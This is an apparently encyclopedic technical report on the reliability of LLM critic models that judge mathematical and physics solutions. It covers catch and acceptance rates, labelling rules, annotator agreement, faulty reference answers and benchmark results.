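# Reliability of LLM critic models for detecting errors in advanced reasoning

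## What a critic model does and how its reliability is measured

A critic model is a large language model that reads a problem and a proposed solution and judges whether the solution is sound. The model that wrote the solution is called the *solver*, and it may be the same model as the critic or a different one. Researchers use critics to grade mathematical proofs, choose among several attempts at one problem, supply rewards for training a solver, and show human reviewers mistakes they would otherwise miss. Many papers call critics verifiers, judges or monitors.

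Most of what critics read is ordinary mathematical prose. A proof checker can mechanically confirm every inference in a proof written in a strict formal language, but a solution in words and symbols needs a reader who can follow it. Few people can do this for olympiad, university and research-level problems, and they work slowly. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a test of critics on recent olympiad problems, required more than 500 hours of human labour to label 200 solutions. A critic model can label the same solutions far faster, but experiments are needed to show whether its judgement can replace an expert's, and the answer depends a good deal on which part of the judgement they measure.

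### The task and its three outputs

The critic receives a problem and a solution, usually split into numbered steps. It returns a *verdict* on whether the solution is valid, a *localisation* of the step where the error occurs, and an *explanation* of the error. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026), a test in engineering statics, applies this format to students' worked solutions, asking for the first wrong step and an explanation addressed to the student. Some researchers also want a correction. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines a critique as a comment on each step, a conclusion giving the verdict and the first wrong step, and a corrected solution. It treats a successful correction as evidence that the critique was good.

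A small invented case shows why the verdict cannot simply follow the final answer.

> **Problem.** A rectangle is 3 cm wide and 6 cm long. What is its area in square centimetres?
>
> **Step 1.** The area of a rectangle is twice the sum of its width and its length.
>
> **Step 2.** The width and the length add up to 9.
>
> **Step 3.** Twice 9 is 18, so the area is 18 square centimetres.

The answer, 18, is correct, but the reasoning is wrong. Step 1 uses the formula for the perimeter, which gives the area here only because 3 × 6 happens to equal 2 × (3 + 6). For a 4 by 6 rectangle, the same steps would give 20 instead of 24. A good critic returns the verdict "flawed", identifies step 1 as the error, and explains that the formula is for the perimeter. The arithmetic in steps 2 and 3 is correct but relies on the wrong formula, so it is debatable whether those steps count as errors. Many test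 designers therefore ask only for the first wrong step.

Like the toy rectangle example, real model solutions often contain a wrong step despite a correct final answer, and this happens more often as problems get harder. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ProcessBench*, had experts with doctoral-level mathematical training check solutions whose final answers were correct. The experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of solutions to grade-school problems from GSM8K, 18.8% for the harder MATH collection, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH, the last two of which include olympiad problems. The solvers were open Qwen and Llama models, all weak by current standards. Stronger models also make such errors. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected physics solutions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 24 of the 154 that reached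 the correct answer contained a reasoning error.

### Answer checks, step scores and written critiques

The easiest way to judge a solution is to compare its final answer with a *reference answer*, which a benchmark or grader supplies as correct. A simple program can often do this. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines an *outcome reward model* as one that reads the problem and the solution and outputs the probability that the final answer is right. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) distinguished errors in the final answer from errors in the reasoning. It recommended outcome feedback wherever a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and feedback on the reasoning elsewhere.

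Checking only the final answer is inadequate for most advanced mathematics. An answer check would pass the rectangle solution despite its faulty reasoning, and it can't be used on a proof, which has no final number to match. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) makes both points and adds that models rewarded in training only for correct final answers often accept flawed proofs, even ones with obvious logical gaps.

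A *process reward model* gives each step of a solution a numerical score but no written explanation. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) built one at OpenAI that outputs, after each step, the probability that the step is correct. They multiplied these probabilities to score the whole solution. Suppose such a model gave the three steps of the rectangle solution 0.05, 0.97 and 0.98. The product is just under 0.05, so the solution would rank near the bottom of a list of solutions, and the low first score would point to step 1. A person would still have to work out what is wrong with that step.

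A critic explains its verdict in words. It can reason at length before giving the verdict, and its explanation contains a specific claim ("this is the perimeter formula") that a person or another model can check in much less time than a full reading would take. But a critique can be wrong in more ways than a step score, which can only be too high or too low. For example, a critique can reach the right verdict for a bad reason.

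### From summaries to olympiad mathematics

In an early OpenAI study of critics, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained models to criticise summaries of short texts by imitating human-written critiques. Human labellers who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than those who worked alone. When the writer of a summary had planted a flaw, labellers found it 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The team also found that models were worse at explaining a flaw than at telling that an answer was flawed, with no clear trend of the gap closing as models grew. A year later, Lightman and colleagues studied step scores in mathematics. They trained one reward model on human labels for about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, and another on final-answer checks. Each model then had to pick the best of many attempts at a problem.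 The step-trained model's picks were right on 78.2% of 500 test problems from MATH, and it beat the answer-trained model regardless of the number of attempts. The two training sets differed in size and make-up, but a smaller experiment with identical solutions also favoured training on steps.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) studied written critiques of computer code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into model-written programs, so they knew what a good critique should mention when they ranked several critiques of each program. The researchers used these rankings to train CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, and the critics caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. But the models' critiques also reported nonexistent bugs much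 more often than the humans' did, and the models that invented more bugs tended to catch more real ones. Counting only the bugs caught would therefore overrate a critic that flags everything.

ProcessBench, which Zheng and colleagues released in December 2024, tests critics and process reward models on the same math problems. It contains 3,400 solutions, most of them to competition and olympiad problems, in which experts labeled the first wrong step, if any. The model must return the number of that step, or −1 if every step is correct. Scores run from 0 to 100 and combine accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on valid ones. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model built for long reasoning, scored 87.9, the open reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview scored 71.5, and GPT-4o scored 61.9. The researchers prompted these three models to act as critics, without special training. The best process reward model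 then available to them scored 42.1, and one they trained on the human labels from *Let's Verify Step by Step* scored 56.5.

Zheng and colleagues attribute the poor performance of existing process reward models partly to how some developers produced training labels. To avoid paying for human labels, these developers estimated how often a given step leads to a correct final answer, and labeled the step good if it often did. This is a poor proxy for a step's correctness on hard problems because a false step can still lead to the right answer, as in the rectangle example.

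Later tests are much harder. In October 2025, Pandit and colleagues tested critics on the same task, naming the first wrong step, using solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had written to olympiad problems from 2024 onwards. Of these problems, 78.5% were open-ended rather than questions with one short answer. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a strong process reward model, scored 37.3, down from 78.3 on ProcessBench. Llama-3.3-70B, prompted as a critic, scored 2.5, down from 58.0. A good ProcessBench score is therefore weak evidence of how well a critic will judge a frontier model's proofs. All the models in both tests now have stronger successors, so the scores apply to those models and solutions and are little guide to the best performance critics can reach.

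### Two rates and two averages

A critic can go wrong in opposite directions. *Over-acceptance* is passing flawed solutions as valid. *Over-strictness* is rejecting valid solutions over harmless omissions or matters of style. Two rates keep these apart:

> **Catch rate** (C) = flawed solutions the critic rejects ÷ all flawed solutions
>
> **Valid-acceptance rate** (A) = valid solutions the critic accepts ÷ all valid solutions

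Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, hides the difference whenever one kind of case outnumbers the other. In the sample that *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) drew from the OpenAI step labels, only 129 of 1,152 steps contained an error. A critic that passed every step without reading it would be right 88.8% of the time and would catch nothing. Researchers therefore combine the two rates in ways that ignore how many cases of each kind a test contains:

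> **Balanced accuracy** = (C + A) ÷ 2
>
> **Balanced F1** = 2 × C × A ÷ (C + A)

Balanced accuracy is the ordinary average of the two rates, and balanced F1 is their harmonic mean. A critic that rejects a fixed share p of solutions at random has a catch rate of p and a valid-acceptance rate of 1 − p, so its balanced accuracy is 50% for any p. Its balanced F1 is 2p(1 − p), which reaches 50% only when p is one half and drops to zero when the critic always gives the same verdict. A critic that does better than chance can therefore have a balanced F1 below 50% if it heavily favors one verdict.

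Real critics do lean. In July 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs and rejected 37.9% of the flawed ones in a test by Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*. The two averages are:

> Balanced accuracy = (37.9 + 96.4) ÷ 2 = 67.15
>
> Balanced F1 = 2 × 37.9 × 96.4 ÷ (37.9 + 96.4) = 54.4

The difference of nearly 13 points comes entirely from the imbalance between the two rates. If M is the balanced accuracy and D is half the distance between the rates, balanced F1 equals M − D²/M. Here D is 29.25, so D²/M is about 12.7. A critic with both rates at 67.15% would score 67.15 on either measure. Because the penalty grows with the square of the distance, balanced F1 is only slightly lower than balanced accuracy when the rates are close, but much lower when they are far apart.

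Neither average shows whether a critic tends to accept flawed proofs or reject valid ones. A critic that catches 37.9% of flawed proofs and accepts 96.4% of valid ones has the same two averages as a critic with those rates swapped. Someone screening proofs before publication might prefer the critic that catches more flawed proofs, while someone who must not discard good work would prefer the one that accepts more valid proofs. The separate rates are therefore useful whenever a paper gives them.

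They also don't show how likely an accepted solution is to be valid, because that depends on how many of the incoming solutions are valid. At the rates in the Claude Opus 4.8 example, if half the proofs that reach the critic are valid, about 61% of those it accepts will be valid. If only one in ten is valid, the figure drops to about 15%. This share is called precision, and it is used to calculate the ordinary F1 score. Balanced F1 uses the catch rate instead, as Pandit and colleagues point out, so the two F1 scores are not interchangeable.

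Scoring scales also differ. *VerifierBench* (2026) is a test of checking programs that models write for AI agents, and is unrelated to the part of *AdvancedMathBench* with the same name. It doubles the balanced accuracy and subtracts 100, so chance performance scores 0 and a balanced accuracy of 67 becomes 34.

### When the right step counts as well

Some scores also depend on whether the critic locates the error. On ProcessBench, a critic gets credit for a flawed solution only if it identifies the first wrong step. The published F1 is the harmonic mean of its success rate on flawed solutions and the rate at which it accepts valid ones. GPT-4o identified the right step in 54.4% of the flawed solutions to MATH problems and accepted 76.6% of the valid ones, for an F1 of 63.6. It must have rejected at least 54.4% of the flawed solutions, since it may have rejected others but picked the wrong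 step. Requiring the location also makes guessing much less effective, because a critic that rejects a flawed eight-step solution and picks a step at random has a one-in-eight chance of being right.

Even a strong critic can score much lower when it must find the first wrong step than when it only has to judge the whole solution. On the solutions in *Hard2Verify*, GPT-5 had a balanced F1 of 89.5 for judging whole solutions and 69.7 for identifying the first wrong step. To distinguish detecting an error from locating it, Yeadon and colleagues report *exact localisation*, the share of all flawed solutions that the critic both rejects and marks wrong at the correct step.

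### Which class is "positive"

Papers differ on what counts as a positive case, so the same term can have opposite meanings. Pandit and colleagues and Kong and colleagues treat a valid solution as a positive, so their "true positive rate" is the valid-acceptance rate. Yeadon and colleagues follow the convention in monitoring, where a positive is an error. Shao and colleagues complain of high false-positive rates, by which they mean that flawed proofs pass as valid, but in a monitoring study the phrase would mean false alarms on sound work.

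| Plain name | Where "positive" means valid | Where "positive" means flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | True negative rate | True positive rate, sensitivity, recall |
| Valid-acceptance rate | True positive rate | True negative rate, specificity |
| Flawed solution accepted | False positive | False negative |
| Valid solution rejected | False negative | False positive |

To avoid the ambiguity, this report labels the figures below with the plain names in the left-hand column, whatever the original paper called the quantity. Balanced accuracy and balanced F1 don't need renaming, because swapping the two rates doesn't change either score.

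### Two ways to train a critic

Many of the critics in these tests are general-purpose models that follow a written instruction. Developers who want a specialised critic mostly use two methods, often one after the other.

In *supervised fine-tuning*, researchers show an existing model many examples of a problem, a solution and a critique, and adjust its parameters to make it more likely to produce each critique when given the matching problem and solution. Saunders and colleagues used critiques written by people. Tang and colleagues gave the model a correct solution to each problem, had it write its own critiques, and kept those that passed a check.

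In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own critiques, a rule or a second model gives each one a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded kinds of critique more likely. CriticGPT's reward came from a model trained to predict human rankings. Shao and colleagues started with a simpler rule. Experts scored each proof 0, 0.5 or 1, the critic scored it too, and the reward for the critic's score was 1 minus the difference between the two scores.

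## How experts label errors and how far they agree

A critic's score depends on the labels as well as on the critic. To calculate a catch rate, researchers need someone to label which solutions are flawed, and to score localisation they also need to know where each flawed solution first goes wrong. A critic that finds an error the labeller overlooked is counted as rejecting a valid solution, and a critic that rightly ignores something harmless the labeller objected to is counted as missing an error. These decisions are hard even for specialists, and research teams have given their specialists different instructions.

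### Three rules for marking a proof

Pandit and colleagues used the strictest rule. Their annotators marked a step wrong if it contained a mistake, made a claim without enough justification, or relied on an earlier wrong step. School examiners often give credit for correct work that follows from an earlier slip, but the team did not, because a competition proof must be right throughout to earn full marks. A solver could claim that a second case works like the first, but the annotator had to check that it does. No step contains a missing case, so annotators marked the last step if the proof as a whole left one out. If the gap was in the proof of an intermediate result, they marked the step that states the result.

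In their physics study at Durham University, Yeadon and colleagues asked only for the earliest step that contains a false claim about the problem, the physics or mathematics, or the solution's own earlier steps. Plausible claims without proof and abandoned approaches did not count as errors. A false statement made while trying an approach did count, even if the solver later corrected it or never used it. The team chose the first false step over the most damaging one because deciding which error did the damage would have required a second, less reliable judgement.

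Kong and colleagues think first-error labels can mislead. Model-written proofs often contain minor slips before the flaw that ruins them, so an annotator who stops at the first error may record the slip and miss the flaw. They therefore had experts read every proof to the end and separate *fatal errors*, which invalidate the overall argument, from *recoverable errors*, which a small correction or an added justification would fix. Each label contains a written analysis, the steps with recoverable errors, the first step with a fatal error, and suggested corrections.

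The three rules can give three different labels to one short proof, such as this invented one:

> **Problem.** Show that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n.
>
> **Step 1.** n³ − n is always divisible by 3.
>
> **Step 2.** n³ − n equals (n − 1) × n × (n + 1), a product of three consecutive whole numbers, and exactly one of these is even.
>
> **Step 3.** So n³ − n is divisible by 2 as well as by 3, and therefore by 6.

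Step 1 is true, but it asserts half of what the problem asks for without giving a reason. Step 2 contains a false statement. When n is 3, the numbers are 2, 3 and 4, and two of them are even. The argument needs only one even number, so the mistake doesn't invalidate it.

| Rule | Steps marked | First error | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandit and colleagues | 1, 2 and 3 | Step 1 | Flawed |
| Yeadon and colleagues | 2 | Step 2 | Flawed |
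| Kong and colleagues | 1 and 2, both recoverable | No fatal error | Valid |

A critic that rejects this proof and points to step 2 gets full credit under the Durham rule. Under the strict rule it has the right verdict but the wrong step, and under the fatal-error rule it has rejected a valid proof. Experts could also disagree while using the same rule. An expert who sees divisibility by 3 as the main part of the problem might call the failure to prove it fatal.

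The choice of rule matters for real solutions too. Yeadon and colleagues examined the 24 physics solutions that reached the correct answer despite a reasoning error. In eight, the error was in an exploratory passage or the solver repaired it. In seven it concerned a side claim, and in another seven it was a numerical or algebraic slip. Only two solutions had a serious gap in the argument for the answer. Experts who were looking for fatal errors would probably have passed many of the other 22.

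Critics don't always receive the rule that the annotators followed. They did in the Durham study, but Pandit and colleagues told critics to reject steps that are wrong, inconsistent with earlier steps or dependent on an earlier error. The annotators had instructions to mark missing justification and forgotten cases, but the critics' prompts mentioned neither. A critic could therefore follow its prompt and still disagree with the labels.

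### Natural and inserted errors

Researchers can collect natural errors, which models make while trying to solve a problem, or insert errors into correct solutions. All three teams above used natural errors because these are the kind a critic will have to detect in use. Yeadon and colleagues point out that inserted errors may not resemble the mistakes models actually make.

Natural errors take a lot of work to label because nobody knows in advance where they are or whether a solution contains any. Pandit and colleagues employed 52 annotators, 35 of whom had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. A first reading took 90 minutes on average and a review took 63, and each solution went through three rounds of review. Annotators could consult the official solution, the internet, mathematical software and language models.

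A collection of natural errors can still be unrepresentative. Kong and colleagues ran a critic model several times on each candidate proof and kept only the proofs on which its verdicts varied, discarding those that were easy to judge. Scores on their test therefore measure performance on difficult cases, and a critic would probably do better on a model's ordinary output.

With inserted errors, researchers know the label from the start and can control what kind of mistake the critic sees. Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues (2026), in *FormalRewardBench*, did this with proofs in Lean, a formal language with its own proof checker. They built 250 pairs of a correct and an incorrect proof, using five kinds of fault:

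- a change to a single detail, such as using the wrong one of two similar hypotheses
- a failed proof with added comments that defend its reasoning
- Python code where the task requires Lean
- a typical mistake of theorem-proving models, such as misapplying a lemma
- a long, sophisticated-looking proof that is wrong

For every kind of fault except the Python code, Lean accepted the correct proof and rejected the incorrect one, so the verdicts did not depend on expert opinion. Pairs like these can show whether confident comments or length alone sway a critic, which is hard to isolate in natural solutions. But they can't show how often the critic would catch a solver's unprompted mistakes, because Claude Opus 4.5 produced the faults on instruction, and few solvers would submit Python instead of a Lean proof. Lean also checks only whether a proof is valid, not whether a critic has explained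 the fault correctly.

### FindTheFlaws

In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) used both kinds of error, across subjects well beyond mathematics. They wanted material for experiments on human oversight of AI, where it matters whether a judge found the real flaw or rejected a solution for some other reason. Most of the flawed solutions therefore include an expert's description of the error or its location.

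| Dataset | Subject | Where the flaws came from |
|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA | Mathematics, physics, engineering, computing, finance | GPT-4 inserted an error into an expert's solution, and the researchers checked and revised it |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | Biology, chemistry, physics | GPT-4 drafted a misleading solution, and a subject expert usually revised it |
| Adversarial MedQA | Medicine | GPT-4 made its own mistakes on exam questions, 80% of which it had answered wrongly |
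| CELS | Contract law, evidence law, surgery, the constructed language Lojban | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each argued for both of two opposite answers |
| Python650 | Programming | GPT-4 inserted bugs into programs and argued for and against each program's correctness |

For GPQA Diamond Plus, the researchers asked experts to make the errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert with time to search the internet. They also asked for a clear first error that other experts would locate at the same step. In Modified TheoremQA, four of the 95 corrupted solutions still reached the correct answer by coincidence.

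The errors in the CELS arguments fall between natural and inserted ones. A model that must defend the wrong answer is likely to make mistakes, but nobody told the models which mistakes to make. In the peer-reviewed version of the paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the flaws in these arguments may differ from those of a deceptive model or a model trained to win debates.

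### How often annotators agree

Yeadon and colleagues measured agreement in a pilot before labelling their main collection. Six annotators, who had a training video and worked examples to learn from, independently marked 18 solutions. On a scale where 1 means that every pair of annotators agreed, the results were:

| Judgement | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Whether the final answer is correct | 0.930 |
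| Whether the solution contains an error | 0.859 |
| Which step contains the first error | 0.434 |
| The same, allowing a difference of one step | 0.643 |

Annotators disagreed most about how to treat exploratory reasoning, which led the team to write its rule about abandoned approaches. The pilot also asked annotators to classify each error and judge the solution's coherence. Most answers fell into one or two categories, and the team dropped both questions.

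In the main study, physicists marked 174 of the 237 solutions. Claude Opus 4.8 separately marked all 237. GPT-5.5 challenged those marks, and Claude gave a final judgement after replying and seeing a second, independent set of marks from GPT-5.5. On the solutions that both covered, the human and AI labels matched 95.6% of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 79.3% of the time on whether the reasoning contained an error. When both identified a first wrong step, they chose the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% for random choice. These percentages compare people with models, so they don't directly measure agreement among physicists, but agreement in the all-human pilot also fell steeply when annotators had to name a step.

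The lead author settled the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. He decided the label for 16 of the 24 solutions with a correct answer and faulty reasoning, so conclusions about these solutions depend heavily on his judgment. The team adds that labellers had the reference answers while they worked, which may have made subtle errors easier to miss when the final answer was right.

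The *FindTheFlaws* labels show similar disagreement in other fields. Two reviewers independently checked nearly all the CELS sentences on surgery and Lojban, and Recchia and colleagues called a sentence ambiguous if only one reviewer objected to it. In surgery, 479 of the 1,077 sentences that at least one reviewer objected to were ambiguous (44%), compared with 308 of 1,410 in Lojban (22%). Reviewers may have agreed more on Lojban because the questions were about its grammar, which has formal rules. The researchers left ambiguous sentences out of their scoring, which makes the remaining labels more trustworthy but also removes borderline cases on which a critic might do badly.

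Even a deliberately inserted error can be hard to locate. Recchia and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 model a correct and a flawed solution to the same problem, told it which was which, and asked it to describe the first error. Its description matched the recorded description for 90.5% of Modified TheoremQA solutions and 78.5% of GPQA Diamond Plus solutions. Some mismatches may be o3's mistakes, but the researchers also see them as a sign that the error's location is ambiguous.

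Agreement was lower still when programmers had to explain what was wrong with an argument about a piece of code. One expert's explanation matched the recorded expert's 59.6% of the time when the argument reached the wrong conclusion about the code, but only 26.4% of the time when it reached the right conclusion through faulty reasoning.

Comparing a critique with an existing label is much easier. When Kong and colleagues gave the model gpt-oss-120b the experts' labels and asked it to grade critiques against them, it agreed with human graders 96.7% of the time. This figure measures how well the model applies the labels, and it would be just as high if some labels were wrong.

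### Faulty reference answers

Reference answers can be wrong too. Yeadon and colleagues took their problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by subject experts. They closely reviewed 99 of its physics questions and judged 16 of the reference answers incorrect or physically defective. Their final study used 79 questions, including 14 whose reference answers they had corrected.

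A much larger review followed in September 2026. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists re-grade six physics benchmarks. For four of them, the reviewers examined 250 questions on which the original grading had rejected every answer from GPT-5.6-Sol. They attributed the rejections to these causes:

| Cause of the rejection | Questions |
|---|---|
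| Faulty question or reference solution | 143 |
| Correct answer that the grader failed to recognise | 95 |
| Real mistake by the model | 12 |

On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, 86 of the 98 rejections came from a faulty question or reference solution. Those 86 make up 43% of the 202 text-only questions, and the true share could be higher because reviewers didn't check the questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had passed. The Durham rate of 16% is not directly comparable because it counts only bad reference answers, in a differently filtered set, while Ansari and colleagues also counted ambiguous questions and missing assumptions.

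One of the faulty questions asks for the value of (1 − cos θ₁₄) ÷ (1 − cos θ₃₄), where each θ is an angle between two stars. The reference answer is −√2, which is impossible because 1 − cos θ is never negative. The correct value is 2 − √2, and the reference solution has an arithmetic error in its last line. In another benchmark, an automatic grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference answer was √6P/18, which is the same quantity.

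The reviewers' labels are also uncertain. Two reviewers examined 196 of the 250 questions and chose the same cause for 140 of them (71.4%). A third reviewer settled the disagreements. On Humanity's Last Exam, 13 of the 24 disagreements were about whether the benchmark or the model was at fault. The reviewers saw a preliminary review written by an AI system, which may have influenced them. Still, there are too few disagreements for real model mistakes to be the main cause of the 250 rejections.

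When researchers use reference answers to decide which solutions are flawed, errors in those answers distort critics' scores. A correct solution that contradicts a wrong reference answer gets labeled "flawed", and a critic that accepts it appears to have missed an error. If researchers tested a critic on the 250 rejected answers and counted them all as flawed, even a perfect critic would accept at least the 95 that the graders had wrongly rejected, so its measured catch rate could not exceed 62%. The problem grows as solvers improve, because real mistakes then make up a smaller share of the answers that graders reject. Proof tests are less affected because experts read the argument itself, but those experts often consult a reference solution. Kong and colleagues had experts check or revise each reference solution first.

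### Reading a localisation score

If two careful annotators name the same step only about half the time, a critic as good as either of them would score about 50% against the other's labels. Labels that have been reviewed several times should be better than one person's, so a critic could score higher against them. But some of its shortfall from 100% would still come from disputable labels rather than its own mistakes. Annotators also agree more on verdicts than on steps, which may explain part of the gap between a critic's verdict score and its localisation score.

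Yeadon and colleagues tested how much ambiguous labels had lowered their localisation scores. On the 19 solutions where the physicists, the AI annotators and the final label all named the same step, critics working without a reference answer found that step 38.2% of the time on average, compared with 26.1% on all 107 flawed solutions. Annotators are more likely to agree on obvious errors, so part of this rise probably comes from easier cases. The critics still missed the agreed step more than half the time, so ambiguous labels alone can't explain their low scores.

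Giving critics credit for flagging a neighbouring step raised their average score by 11.1 percentage points, but it would have raised the score of a critic that flagged steps at random by 13.6 points. The increase is therefore no evidence that the critics had nearly found the right step.

Localisation scores are most useful for comparing critics on the same solutions with the same labels, because a large difference is then unlikely to come from ambiguity alone. Scores from tests with different labelling rules cannot be compared in this way, because the same critic can score differently under each rule. In the divisibility proof, for example, a critic that always objects to missing justification would be right under the strict rule and wrong under the Durham rule.

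## How often critics miss errors and reject sound work

Experts agree more often on whether a solution is correct than on where an error is, so verdict scores depend less on disputable labels than localisation scores do. Three large tests measure how well critics judge whether advanced mathematics written by models is correct. Pandit and colleagues used olympiad problems, and Kong and colleagues used problems from undergraduate courses and doctoral qualifying exams. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) used university problems in ten subjects, from differential equations to graph theory.

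| Test | Date | Solutions | Solvers | Models tested as critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard2Verify (Pandit and colleagues) | October 2025 | 200 solutions, 1,860 steps, 80 problems | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 | 29, including process reward models |
| QEDBench (Gonzalez and colleagues) | February 2026 | More than 1,300 proofs, 272 problems | Five, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro | 7 |
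| AdvancedMathBench (Kong and colleagues) | July 2026 | 888 proofs | Various leading models | 10 |

GPT-5 scored a balanced F1 of 89.5 for verdicts in the first test, and the newer GPT-5.5 scored 76.0 in the third. The lower score does not show that critics got worse, because the labelling rules differ and Kong and colleagues kept only proofs that were hard to judge.

### Scores on olympiad solutions

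The experts who labelled the olympiad solutions marked 780 of the 1,860 steps as wrong. A solution counted as flawed if it had even one wrong step, which meant that few long solutions passed. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 72 of the solutions, and only four of those were valid.

Pandit and colleagues asked each critic to label every step of a solution and counted the solution as rejected if the critic marked any step wrong. A critic could therefore get credit for rejecting a flawed solution even if it marked a step other than the one with the error. In a separate task, the critic had to identify the first wrong step.

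| Model | Balanced F1, whole solution | Balanced F1, first wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 83.3 | 45.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 64.9 | 37.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 33.6 | 21.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 28.2 | 2.5 |

The small open model gpt-oss-20B came within about six points of GPT-5 at judging whole solutions but was 24 points behind at finding the first wrong step. All the models in the table are critics except Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model.

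Some of the difference between the two columns comes from how the researchers asked the question. When they took the first step a critic labeled wrong in its step-by-step labels, instead of asking directly for the first wrong step, GPT-5's score rose from 69.7 to 75.7 and gpt-oss-20B's from 45.3 to 57.8, but the score of ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B fell from 45.2 to 33.6.

### Scores on university proofs

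Kong and colleagues reported both rates for every critic. These are some of their results for verdicts alone, which ignore whether the critic gave the right reason:

| Critic | Catch rate | Valid-acceptance rate | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest reasoning setting) | 73.3% | 78.9% | 76.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6% | 78.1% | 74.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 66.9% | 82.5% | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.0% | 66.9% | 65.9 |
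| Qwen3.5-397B | 55.2% | 91.5% | 68.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.0% | 94.0% | 64.4 |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 38.7% | 95.2% | 55.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9% | 96.4% | 54.4 |

Even the best critic in this test missed more than a quarter of the flawed proofs and rejected more than a fifth of the valid ones. Intern-S2-Preview-35B may have been at a particular disadvantage, because its inconsistent verdicts were used to decide which proofs stayed in the test.

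For QEDBench, 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading proofs on a scale from 0 to 1. Gonzalez and colleagues counted a score of 0.9 or more as a pass, and 67.7% of the proofs passed. They gave seven critics a rubric for each problem and compared the critics' passes with the experts'. They define the *leniency rate* as the share of flawed proofs that a critic passed, which is 100% minus the catch rate.

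| Critic | Leniency rate | Catch rate | Valid-acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 34.4% | 65.6% | 89.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 64.9% | 83.9% |
| Grok 4 | 39.4% | 60.6% | 89.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.1% | 58.9% | 92.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 41.5% | 58.5% | 92.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | 59.5% | 40.5% | 93.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.1% | 27.9% | 96.6% |

For these figures, the critics used a rubric that penalises advanced theorems a student on the course would not have met, while the experts' rubric allows them. Some of the rejected "valid" proofs may therefore have broken a rule that only the critics had to apply. When the critics used the experts' rubric, their leniency rates were slightly higher, at 38.0% for GPT-5.2 Pro, 39.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 74.8% for Llama 4 Maverick. The critics also had to give a score before writing any explanation, which may have worsened the results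 of models that do better when they write out their reasoning first.

Agreement with experts on the overall pass rate is poor evidence that a critic can judge individual proofs. Using the experts' rubric, DeepSeek-V3 passed 72.2% of all proofs, closer to the experts' 67.7% than any other critic. But it passed 39.6% of the flawed proofs and rejected 12.3% of the valid ones. Because there were about twice as many valid proofs as flawed ones, the two kinds of mistake partly cancelled out in the total.

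### Over-acceptance

The weakest critics fail by accepting almost everything. In the olympiad test, GPT-4.1 had a balanced accuracy of 58.9 and a balanced F1 of 33.6 on whole solutions. Those scores are possible only if one of its two rates, for catching errors and for accepting valid solutions, was about 98% and the other about 20%. The catch rate was almost certainly the 20%, because Pandit and colleagues found that weaker critics' catch rates fall towards zero while their valid-acceptance rates rise towards 100%.

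*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi et al., 2026) compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with four smaller open models on three collections of expert-graded olympiad proofs. The smaller models accepted flawed proofs more often, by 13.3 percentage points on average, but rejected valid proofs at nearly the same rate, with a difference of 1.1 points.

The team found two notable patterns in the small models' mistaken acceptances. Sometimes the critic repeated the proof's faulty argument word for word and then approved it. At other times it identified a missing justification, supplied one itself, and graded the proof as if the justification had been there. Filling such gaps would be useful in a collaborator, but a critic that does so without reporting it is no longer evaluating the proof it was given.

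Presentation may also sway some critics. Gonzalez and colleagues found that proofs with denser mathematical typesetting tended to get higher scores from Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.16, but not from GPT-5.2 Pro. These correlations account for less than 3% of the variation in scores, so formatting can explain only a little of the leniency.

Strong models can also accept too much flawed work. Claude Opus 4.8 had the second-highest score for writing undergraduate proofs in AdvancedMathBench but the lowest catch rate of the ten critics. A model's skill at solving problems therefore doesn't reliably predict how strictly it will check solutions.

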